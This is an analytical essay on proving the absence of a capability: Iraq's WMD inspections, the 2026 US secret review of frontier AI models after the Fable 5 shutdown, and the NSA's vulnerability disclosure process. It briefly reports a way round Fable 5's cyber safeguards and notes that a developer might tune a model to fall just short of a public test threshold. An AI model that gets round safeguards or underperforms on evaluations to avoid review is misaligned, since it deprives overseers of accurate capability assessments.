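In July 1991 Iraq still had undeclared chemical and biological weapons, and Saddam ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of them in secret. The Iraqis kept too few records to prove later what they had destroyed. Amir al-Saadi, one of Saddam's advisers, later compared the damage this did to Iraq with the damage from invading Kuwait. When Iraqi officials began to admit the destruction in 1992, several of them separately said they had kept it secret because they feared that revealing still more hidden weapons would bring an attack.

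In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was obstructing inspectors more to keep its options open than to hide past misdeeds. Braut-Hegghammer thinks that this judgment was sensible at the time, but that officials in several governments never seriously reconsidered it.

### Why an absence is hard to prove

Finding one hidden warhead proves that a state has weapons. A search that finds nothing may mean that there are none, or that the inspectors looked in the wrong places. How much it should reassure anyone depends on how likely the search was to find weapons if they existed.

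Suppose officials think there is an 80 percent chance that a state is hiding weapons, and a search finds nothing. If the search had a 90 percent chance of finding any weapons that were there, the officials should lower their estimate to 29 percent. (The chance that weapons exist and the search missed them is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the chance that there are none is 0.2, so the new estimate is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.2) ≈ 0.29.) If the search had only a 30 percent chance, the estimate should fall only to 74 percent.

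A state that makes a late admission is being more honest, but its next denial becomes less believable for two reasons. The admission shows that the state's last "complete" declaration was false, which raises the estimated chance that it is still hiding something. If inspectors had missed what the state admits, the admission also shows that they are worse at finding things than everyone thought, which lowers the estimated chance that they would find anything still hidden.

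Inspectors can also estimate how many weapons a state made, subtract those it used and those they can confirm it destroyed, and ask about the rest. For example, if a state filled 1,000 shells, fired about 600 in a war and has the remains of 250, then about 150 are missing. The state may have hidden them, or its army may have kept bad records. Iraq secretly destroyed weapons in 1991, which left gaps like this that nobody could ever close completely.

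By 1992, UN inspectors were privately telling Washington and London that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that most of the remaining work was accounting. But the resolution demanded complete disarmament, so the gaps in the accounts still mattered.

### The defection of Hussein Kamel

By early 1995 UNSCOM had strong evidence of a biological weapons programme, which Iraq had always denied. Tariq Aziz, Saddam's deputy prime minister, wanted to admit it to satisfy France and Russia, which favoured easing sanctions. Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden the biological programme inside its chemical declarations, so admitting it would reopen questions about the chemical programme. As a compromise, Iraq admitted in July that it had produced biological agents but said it had never put them into weapons. This was hard to believe because Iraq had made the agents in bulk.

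Kamel had also been feuding with Saddam's family, and in August he fled to Jordan and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence. Officials in Baghdad did not know how much he would reveal. They had burned about a quarter of their hidden documents when someone thought of blaming Kamel for the rest. Soldiers drove the remaining papers to his chicken farm at night, and an official then invited the inspectors to look. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as though someone had thrown dirt on them to make them look old.

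According to CIA reviews written after the invasion, cited in Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), Iraq handed over these papers in a real attempt to come clean while saving face, and its major concealment ended in 1995. But at the time, the papers and Iraq's new admissions revealed more extensive work on biological bombs and warheads than the UN had suspected, and Western governments concluded that Iraq was very good at deception. UNSCOM began investigating how Iraq hid things, which meant asking to visit military sites and Saddam's palaces.

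*Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020) quotes Gudrun Harrer's book on the nuclear inspections, which describes the same problem on a smaller scale. If the Iraqis admitted to having one machine that the inspectors seemed to have forgotten, they would be asked what else they had left out.

Two incidents in 1998 ended what trust remained. First, American tests found traces linked to the nerve agent VX on pieces of missile warheads that Iraq said it had never filled with chemicals. French and Swiss tests were inconclusive, and Iraq accused the Americans of tampering with the samples. Then inspectors found an air force document listing the chemical munitions Iraq had used against Iran, which could have helped them account for Iraq's chemical weapons. Iraqi officials seized it from the chief inspector's hands because they feared that Iran would use such records to sue for damages.

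In August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating. Saddam had told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". The inspectors left in December, just before four days of American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years.

### The last declaration

In early 2002 Iraqi officials considered rebutting new American accusations by publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers. Braut-Hegghammer found from the correspondence that they decided against it because publication would have exposed former suppliers, revealed details of Iraq's missiles and spread knowledge of how to make banned weapons. Nobody objected that it would expose a current programme.

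In November the Security Council found Iraq in breach of its obligations and demanded a new declaration within weeks. Iraq delivered thousands of pages on December 7. Its officials had removed some previously declared historical information because they worried that anything ambiguous would help those who wanted war, but the omissions made Iraq look evasive.

UN inspectors, now led by Blix, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before they left on March 18, 2003. Meanwhile, Iraqi officials banned any mention of nerve gas in communications so that a stray phrase could not be used against them. That February, US Secretary of State Colin Powell played the Security Council an intercepted order of this kind as evidence of concealment.

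American troops invaded two days after the inspectors left. Duelfer's team found no stocks of any military significance.

### Bluff or fear

One explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. The Duelfer report found that senior Iraqi officials regarded Iran as their main enemy, and that Saddam thought the UN's uncertainty made Iran hesitate. He worried that inspections would reveal Iraq's weakness. In a declassified FBI interview, he said he had lied about WMD to keep Iran guessing, according to the National Security Archive (2013). He may also have wanted to intimidate enemies at home. In March 1991 his forces had dropped nerve gas on Shia rebels in the south.

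Iraq would then have faced conflicting pressures, because Washington punished it for seeming armed and Iran might have attacked it for seeming weak. In the unravelling model, silence makes a state look weak, but Washington took Iraq's silence as a sign of hidden strength because a disarmed state had good reason to prove that it had disarmed.

The evidence that Saddam deliberately bluffed is weaker than it first appears. His former officials told Duelfer's team that he never discussed bluffing as a policy, though many were prisoners who feared prosecution. Saddam may have preferred to say he had fooled Iran rather than admit he had lost control of events. Pauly, who also drew on the captured records, found no new evidence of a bluff. A leader trying to frighten Iran also had no obvious reason to deny for years that he had ever had biological weapons, or to order full cooperation with inspectors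 in December 2002.

Braut-Hegghammer offers the other explanation in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), an article in *International Security*. She argues that Iraq's leaders had two bad options. Each new admission of past cheating made it less likely that sanctions would end, but continued denial also kept them in place. The leaders had trouble controlling their own officials, which made the dilemma worse. Political scientists call this kind of trouble a principal-agent problem, in which the people who carry out orders have interests and information that the person giving the orders does not share.

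Subordinates feared that a disclosure would anger Saddam even if he had authorised it. Ministers spent hours in early 2003 pleading with staff to believe that the order to cooperate was genuine. Some scientists hid documents and centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. The arms ministry concealed purchases from the directorate that was supposed to enforce UN rules. Saddam's frequent boasts had also misled his own side. His generals were surprised to learn in December 2002 that Iraq had no WMD, and some ministers still wondered whether he was hiding something.

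In 2001 Saddam asked his arms minister whether he was running any programmes that Saddam didn't know about. The minister took the question as a test of his loyalty and said no. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the government asked questions like this to find out what its own scientists were doing, but an intelligence analyst might think Saddam was inviting the minister to offer to restart the weapons programmes.

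Her explanation fits the years after 1995 better. The bluff may have mattered more at the start, when Saddam still hoped to rebuild his arsenal soon, and the two motives could have reinforced each other. Pauly accepts much of her account but thinks it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. He argues that threats work only if the target believes compliance will end the punishment, and Iraq's leaders had stopped believing this.

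### Whether Iraq had a better option

Iraq could have disclosed everything in the spring of 1991, when the weapons and documents still existed and its own scientists recommended doing so. The declaration would probably have been believed, at least about the weapons themselves, because inspectors could have counted them and watched their destruction. It would still have shocked foreign governments, and Iraqi officials had personal reasons to fear it. They had tested biological weapons on political prisoners and talked among themselves about the Nuremberg trials.

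Whether Washington would have accepted it is much less clear. Rolf Ekéus, who ran UNSCOM until 1997, later said that lifting the sanctions would have been too politically damaging for American leaders. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said that Iraq's compliance on WMD would not be enough, and in 1998 Congress made removing Saddam official policy. But support for sanctions was fading in the Security Council by summer 1995. If Iraq had not just been caught lying again, France and Russia might have won at least partial relief.

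The secret destruction of weapons in July 1991 is the clearest case of institutional failure. Keeping the weapons would have preserved some military strength, and handing them to UNSCOM would have earned Iraq credit for disarming, but destroying them in secret achieved neither. Fear of an attack explains the secrecy, but not why officials kept no usable proof for later. Saddam admitted to his American interrogators that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake.

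Kamel's decision to declare as little as possible is harder to judge. If Saddam wanted to end sanctions, it was a failure, because Kamel rejected better advice from people who knew the programmes. If Saddam still hoped to keep some weapons, concealment served that aim until the inspectors proved more thorough than he expected.

By early 2003 Iraq probably had no good options left. Pauly concludes that nothing Saddam did could have prevented the invasion, and cites President George W. Bush saying privately that American forces would go in even if Saddam left the country. This resembles the commitment problem that Fearon described, except that here the stronger side couldn't make a believable promise.

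Whether the invasion was an institutional failure depends on what Washington wanted. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), a review of the scholarship, divides historians into those who think the main aim was to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and terrorism, and those who think it was to preserve and extend American dominance. If the aim was protection, invading in March looks like a failure, because Blix thought the remaining questions could be settled within months and American officials could have waited. The Pentagon warned that the assembled troops could not stay ready through the summer heat, but that was a small problem compared with a war. If the aim was to remove Saddam whatever weapons he had, waiting for the inspectors would have gained nothing.

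In a 2006 review obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), the CIA faulted its analysts for failing to look at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism". They treated concealed documents as evidence of hidden weapons and gave too little weight to the possibility that Iraqi officials were hiding evidence of past crimes.

### What a state should do, and where AI differs

A state that has to prove it has given up a capability should destroy what it has in front of witnesses, declare everything at once and keep the records. It first needs a firm promise of what it will get in return. A government demanding the proof should say which punishments will end and when, and should make it safe to admit past violations. Blix's offer in 1991 was a small attempt at this, but he could not promise that the Security Council would agree.

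AI would make some of this harder. Inspectors could watch a missile burn and count the pieces, but deleting a model's weights doesn't prove that no other copies exist. The closest substitute for counting warheads may be counting AI chips and measuring the electricity that data centres use. This could reveal a large training run, but it would be much worse at detecting a stolen model running on a few machines.

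Proof that a government lacks an AI capability would also go out of date faster than proof that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq's arms minister estimated that restarting mustard gas production would take six months, and a nuclear weapon would have taken far longer. A government without a capable AI model can download an open-weight one in a day. A government could even make a false declaration in good faith, because it may not know how capable its own companies' models are.

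No state is in Iraq's position over AI. The Security Council could demand access to any building because Iraq had just lost a war, and even then Saddam resisted, partly because he thought inspectors would help American bombers find him. The United States and China would each have to agree to inspections by the other, and both have military secrets they would want to protect.

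## Washington's secret review of frontier models, 2026

In 2026, US officials thought some American AI models were worth hiding, but private companies owned the models, and no law let the government approve or refuse their release. Between June and December, the government nevertheless came to influence who could use several of the world's strongest models, and when, under rules it did not publish.

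### Mythos and the order that followed

Anthropic, not the government, made the first decision to hold a model back. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and gave it only to selected partners. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, Anthropic said this would let them strengthen their defences against cyberattacks before the technology became widely available. By announcing the model, Anthropic let everyone, including Beijing, know that the capability existed, even though very few could use it.

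The announcement changed the administration's position, and officials now wanted to see new models early. President Trump had revoked Joe Biden's AI order on his first day in office, and the law firm Lewis Brisbois describes his administration as consistently resisting anything that might impede AI innovation.

The government already had a way to test frontier models before release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out in May that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had been testing unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and that many other leading labs had just signed up. The institute backed a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, which would need no new law, for labs to show CAISI any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. It warned that a formal checkpoint "will inevitably become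 a tool of political power".

The White House drafted an executive order, which Trump was due to sign on May 21. He refused a few hours beforehand, after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR. Trump said he didn't want the government to slow innovation. On June 2 he signed a milder version in private.

### What the order classifies

The order gave agencies 60 days to build a review system. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, were to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. They were also to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. It is unclear from the wording whether the threshold is also classified. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

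The same agencies were to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government up to 30 days' access before passing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. This part of the White House order requires confidentiality to protect the companies' models and intellectual property, but it doesn't contain the word "classified". So officials were free to publish the framework, although the order made the test secret.

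The order also rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration had little choice, because the order cites no law that would allow licensing and the courts would have blocked a licensing requirement at once.

The order covers only hacking ability. Officials also worried that models could help people make biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, but the classified test does not have to measure that.

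### The directive of June 12

About a week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. It kept the related Mythos 5 for a restricted group. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped Anthropic test the safeguards, for thousands of hours in total.

At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to block both models for every foreign national, in any country, including its own foreign employees. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

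The government gave its reason only in general terms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details. The company understood that the government had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards; Amazon researchers had reportedly found it.

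Anthropic called the evidence thin. It said the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The government published neither the method nor any test of its own, so outsiders had only Anthropic's account to rely on. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

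The government's motives were harder to judge because of its quarrel with Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June decision arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether the decision was motivated by safety or by dislike of the company.

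The legal basis was also weak. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects that a foreign user has only potential access to answers the model hasn't yet written, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access doesn't count as an export. The department might have controlled the models directly, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the Biden-era rule that created the category for model weights.

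The department lifted its controls in two steps. On June 26 it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the department ended the controls on June 30 and that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that, in return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models and restrict Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. The department often explains its export restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but it negotiated these terms in private. The Atlantic Council points out that this leaves the next company without guidance.

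The directive was a poor way to keep a secret from China. A product that hundreds of millions of people could use disappeared in one evening, so Beijing learned that American officials feared something the product could do. The order also made no exception for allies, so as written it barred the staff of the British institute that had just helped to test the safeguards.

### OpenAI's limited release

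On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It had planned to open the model to everyone but said it limited the launch at the government's request. Altman publicly called the change "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

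Most customers waited about two weeks for a model that selected companies already had. The order provides for early access by trusted partners but does not limit how long everyone else must wait. De Mooy reports that by August roughly 100 organisations had access under the government's informal process, which had no published criteria for inclusion.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says it is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That seems likely, though OpenAI also had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government. The two cases raised a different worry abroad, because countries that depend on American AI had no part in either decision. Reddy notes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, written for an Indian newsletter, that Washington used its "voluntary" system to shape the release terms of two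 of the most powerful models within weeks.

### The framework that the White House kept back

The White House said on August 3 that the framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House refused to publish the framework or say who had seen it, although only the tests and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

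Some of the contents leaked to Axios. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which summarises the leak, reports that reviewers keep the models in secure environments and that the framework limits use of a new model by the company's own staff during the 30 days. It also says the framework exempts open-source models and is classified, which contradicts Constantin. This matters to anyone suing for a copy, because a government can much more easily defend withholding a classified document in court.

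Exempting open-weight models is odd if the purpose is safety, since nobody can recall them after release. The exemption makes more sense if officials mainly want an early look at the strongest American models, which were closed. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called in September for the framework to be published, and that the government had mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. Exempt developers also need to know where the exemption ends.

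Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say which companies took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman chose to disclose that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive". In the unravelling model, such announcements would soon make other companies' silence look suspicious. But the public doesn't know which models are covered, so it can't tell a company that failed a review from one that never had to take part. Dye's model of uninformed managers predicts that silence can last under these conditions.

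In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has a copy of it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent. The question about foreign governments matters especially to Britain, because its institute tests American models before release.

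### The lawsuit and the 132 pages

Protect Democracy, an American campaign group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records with some exceptions, and then sued. The government sent a first batch of records by mid-September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the writer and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) describes 132 pages with almost everything blanked out.

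The records showed that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. This added little, since the June order had already given the president's science adviser a consulting role. The records contained no test, threshold, time limit or list of partners.

Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret terms and criteria invite corruption, as well as mistakes that openness could prevent. She expected to agree soon on a schedule for further releases.

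### A public accord without a standard

On September 29 Trump and the heads of large AI companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's new name for AI. Trump posted the accord on his social network the same day. The other signatories were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk for xAI.

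According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should do four things:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including the risk that they hack into other systems.
2. Have an internal team check that this monitoring works.
3. Bring in an independent outside auditor to assess it.
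4. Set up an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is much easier to read than the framework but much weaker. It sets no level of capability at which a company must stop or tell the government, and the auditors report to the company's own board. Trump called it "morally binding". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist interviewed for the article, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

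The accord let Trump show voters that he was acting on AI while telling reporters that companies should police themselves. Voters knew that his agencies had intervened over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but not what standard the agencies applied or how often they did so.

### Rejected models

In December VandeHei reported that the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally delaying their release. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He didn't name the models or the companies, and it isn't clear what rejection means under a voluntary system. A developer may have withdrawn a model after a warning, or changed it and tried again. His report relies on unnamed sources, but the cases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 make it believable.

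Here the government withheld from the public both the models and the fact that it had intervened. VandeHei found no clear reason for hiding this heavier regulation. He reported a fear that China might steal the labs' work, but linked it to a separate request that the labs pause some encryption research. He approved of the government's approach and argued that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack top models as an enemy would.

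### The pressures on the White House

Rivalry with China was an argument both for delaying new models and for releasing them quickly. In his letter, Lutnick justified the June directive by citing the danger from Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Stratfor, a geopolitical forecasting firm, warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that similar restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell their models abroad. A secret review let the White House restrict models case by case without announcing a policy that would slow the industry.

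The agencies also had their own interests. The order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and gave the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, only a consulting role. Some officials complained that this handed CAISI's work to a new group, according to Gizmodo. CAISI was in no position to resist. Its new head, Collin Burns, left after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to a letter from Khanna (2026) to Lutnick. But the Commerce Department still controlled exports, which gave it a way to stop a model when the voluntary system couldn't.

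Anthropic had said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", while OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI. Neither publicly asked for a secret framework. But secrecy gives firms that have read the rules an advantage over those that haven't, and firms that depend on the government's goodwill have reason not to complain too loudly.

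Members of Congress from both parties pressed for more openness. On June 30 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked that CAISI be allowed to publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued in his letter that CAISI's reports on flaws in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Eight days later CAISI published a report on a Chinese model, which met his main concern. It rated the model about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at hacking, but both American models had been public for months.

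Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in August that even these reports had become narrower. CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. Members of Congress introduced several bills, including the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require transparency, security testing and independent audits.

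### What needs to be secret

The strongest argument for secrecy is the harm that publishing the tests could do. A realistic test of hacking ability may use unrepaired flaws, and publishing it would let a rival repair them or use them first. Even if the flaws are harmless, the choice of targets could reveal which systems the NSA wants to attack or is struggling to defend. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, which would make the scores meaningless.

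Early access is also valuable in itself. If the NSA has a model for 30 days before anyone else outside the company, it can search for weaknesses in American and foreign systems. Publishing the results during that time would prompt the owners of the foreign systems to start looking for weaknesses themselves.

These arguments don't apply equally to every part of the review. The table shows what a rival could gain from each part and who else has a use for it.

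| Part of the review | What a rival could gain | Who else needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test tasks | Flaws to repair or exploit, and material to train on | Outside experts with security clearance, to check the tests |
| Exact pass mark | A hint of what the NSA considers dangerous | Developers planning a release |
| Kinds of ability that trigger review | Little, since the order already names cyberattack | Developers and investors |
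| Time limits, appeals and rules for choosing partners | Almost nothing | Developers, customers and smaller firms |
| Results for a released model | Little it couldn't measure for itself | Customers and allied governments |
| Results for an unreleased model | How far ahead the American labs are | Congress, in private |

Deciding what to disclose is hardest for unreleased models. De Mooy wants the government to announce promptly whenever a review leads to a restriction, and to give its reasons. If the model is already on sale, the announcement does little harm, because its disappearance is public anyway. If nobody has heard of the model, Beijing would learn from the announcement that a lab has made something alarming. De Mooy also proposes a yearly report on the number, length and outcomes of reviews, which would reveal very little to Beijing but let Congress see how often reviews lead to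 restrictions.

The case against secrecy is that outsiders cannot judge the review. If the tests are too easy, dangerous models will pass, and if they are too strict or officials apply them selectively, companies will suffer without knowing why. The Center for American Progress imagines a White House giving early access to one political party but not the other before an election. There is no evidence that this happened, but the secret rules would make it hard to detect.

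Secrecy also weakens the review as a signal to allies and foreign customers. Without a published standard, they can't see what it means for an American model to pass and have to take Washington's word for it. After June 12, they also have to consider that Washington might cut them off.

### Whether Washington could have published a standard

The old export rules on encryption, which combined published key-length limits with secret assessments, gave officials a template for reviewing frontier models in secret. The template is harder to apply to AI because a model's hacking ability is uncertain until somebody tests it, whereas a company knows an encryption product's key length before selling it and anyone can check it.

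The most obvious substitute is the amount of computing used in training. De Mooy notes that earlier American policy set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union uses 10²⁵. Developers can calculate this number in advance, but it's a poor guide to danger. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computing, and a little additional training can give a finished model new abilities without pushing it over the threshold.

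A threshold based on ability would work better, and by late July Washington had already helped publish a suitable measure, the simulated network attack in the Anglo-American report on Kimi K3. Britain's institute, UK AISI, also publicly describes the kinds of test it uses. It measures particular skills with narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, and uses simulated networks to measure whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. It publishes results for open-weight models without releasing every task.

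The White House could have combined public and classified tests. For example, it could have announced that a developer must notify the government if its model completes a public simulated attack of a given length unaided, and that the NSA would then run classified tests to decide whether the model is covered. A developer might train its model to fall just short of the public threshold, but the government could reduce that risk by also running the classified tests on some models below it.

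The published part could also have answered the procedural questions that De Mooy raises. She suggests a maximum review period, after which the company may release its model unless the government cites a legal power to stop it. The review would end in one of a few set outcomes, each with written reasons, and the company could appeal to a different authority. These rules don't depend on what the tests contain. But calling such a system voluntary would have been awkward, and a right of appeal means little if the government has no legal power to block a release.

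The White House probably didn't publish the terms of the review partly because a formal threshold with deadlines and outcomes would have looked like the licensing that the order disclaims. Companies could also have challenged it in court more easily than a private understanding. Publication would have reopened the dispute that made Trump refuse the first draft, because he would have had to defend AI rules in public while saying that he opposed them.

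Agency routine may explain the rest of the secrecy, since the order had given the NSA the central role. Officials may also have known the tests were immature and not wanted to commit to a standard they would soon have to change. Semafor's columnist compared AI to the aircraft of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of experience and regulation. Immature tests are a good reason to revise a published standard often, as export officials do with chips, but a weak reason to hide the time limits.

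Whether this was an institutional failure depends on what the White House wanted. If it wanted to protect American secrets without slowing the industry, hiding the procedures was a mistake, because it protected nothing a rival could use and left companies unsure when they could release their products. Officials had precedents for a better system and 60 days to write one. If the White House mainly wanted freedom to decide each case as it liked, secrecy served it well, and most of the harm fell on companies, customers and allies.

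## When the NSA discloses a flaw: software bugs and the encryption warning of December 2026

The NSA's role in reviewing AI models is new, but the agency has long had to choose between exploiting and reporting vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or encryption methods that an attacker could use. If NSA analysts find one in a common product, they can use it to spy on foreign governments, or they can tell the manufacturer, who will repair the product for everyone, including those governments. In December 2026 the agency faced a similar choice over encryption flaws that AI companies had found.

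### Codebreakers and codemakers

The NSA intercepts and decodes foreign communications and also protects the US government's own. It sets encryption rules for national security systems, the networks that hold classified information or support military and intelligence operations. For example, the NSA (2022) published requirements meant to keep these systems safe from future quantum computers.

The NSA's two jobs, spying on foreign communications and protecting American ones, conflicted less when each country built its own cipher machines. Now a Russian ministry and an American hospital may run the same operating system and use the same encryption, so the NSA can't get a flaw repaired in one place and keep it open in the other.

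Keeping a flaw secret can sometimes help the NSA both protect American communications and break foreign ones. In 1974, IBM researchers designing the future Data Encryption Standard discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers of that type. They strengthened their design against it and, at the NSA's request, kept the technique secret until two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it around 1990. For about 16 years, Americans had a cipher that resisted the attack, while the NSA could use it against foreign ciphers that didn't.

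A later case damaged the agency's reputation. In 2006 NIST, the American standards agency, approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Cryptographers soon noticed that whoever chose its constants could have built in a way to predict its output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done this, and NIST dropped the generator. Since then, people have had some reason to wonder whether the NSA's advice about encryption is meant to protect communications or to help the agency spy on them.

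### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

"Equities" is Washington jargon for the interests that different agencies have in a decision. The US government has had a formal process for weighing them since about 2010, and the White House published its charter in November 2017.

Ten bodies sit on the Equities Review Board. The Defense Department (which includes the NSA and Cyber Command), the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have the most use for secret flaws, and the Justice Department has some through the FBI. The others are Homeland Security, Treasury, State, Commerce, Energy and the White House budget office. The NSA also supplies the secretariat, which handles the paperwork, even though it has a stake in the decisions.

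The process works like this:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, not yet publicly known, submits it to the secretariat, which notifies the other members within one working day.
2. The members have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it.
3. Those that do have seven working days to agree on whether to disclose the flaw. If they can't, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary, and the losing agency can appeal to the National Security Council.
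4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the manufacturer, within seven working days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

On the defensive side, the members ask how widely Americans use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and whether enough users would install a repair. The last question matters because attackers can study a repair to learn where the flaw was. The members weigh these answers against the flaw's value for spying, policing and warfare, and consider whether the government has another way to get the same information. They also consider the damage to relations with industry and foreign governments if the government's knowledge of the flaw became public.

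Suppose, with invented numbers, that using a flaw for a year yields intelligence worth 10, and that an adversary using it against Americans for a year would do 100 in damage. Keeping the flaw secret is then worthwhile only if the chance of an adversary getting it is below 10 percent a year. Researchers' estimates of the chance that someone else finds the same flaw fall on both sides of that threshold. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study of more than 200 secret hacking tools, put it at 5.7 percent a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked mostly at flaws in browsers and phones and put it at 15 to 20 percent. Over five years, the chance is about one in four at the RAND rate and about two in three at 20 percent a year.

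The charter allows intermediate options between keeping a flaw secret and publishing it. The government can tell some users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, limit its own use of the flaw, inform allies secretly, or alert the manufacturer indirectly.

There are two exceptions. An agency can withhold a flaw from the board if an agreement with a foreign or private partner forbids disclosure, or if a sensitive operation depends on the flaw. A classified annex sets out the details. The agency reports these flaws to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many there are. An agreement with a seller had already kept a method from review in 2016, when the FBI paid a contractor to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the method because it had not bought the technical details.

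In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. It didn't say how long it had used them first, or how serious the other 9 percent were. The government's first public count, for 2023, listed 39 disclosures, ten of them flaws that reviewers had earlier decided to keep secret, so the yearly reconsideration does lead to some disclosures.

### EternalBlue

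EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take over a machine across a network without its user doing anything. The Washington Post reported in 2017, citing former officials, that the agency had used the tool for more than five years, gathered a great deal of intelligence with it, and discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that it should tell Microsoft.

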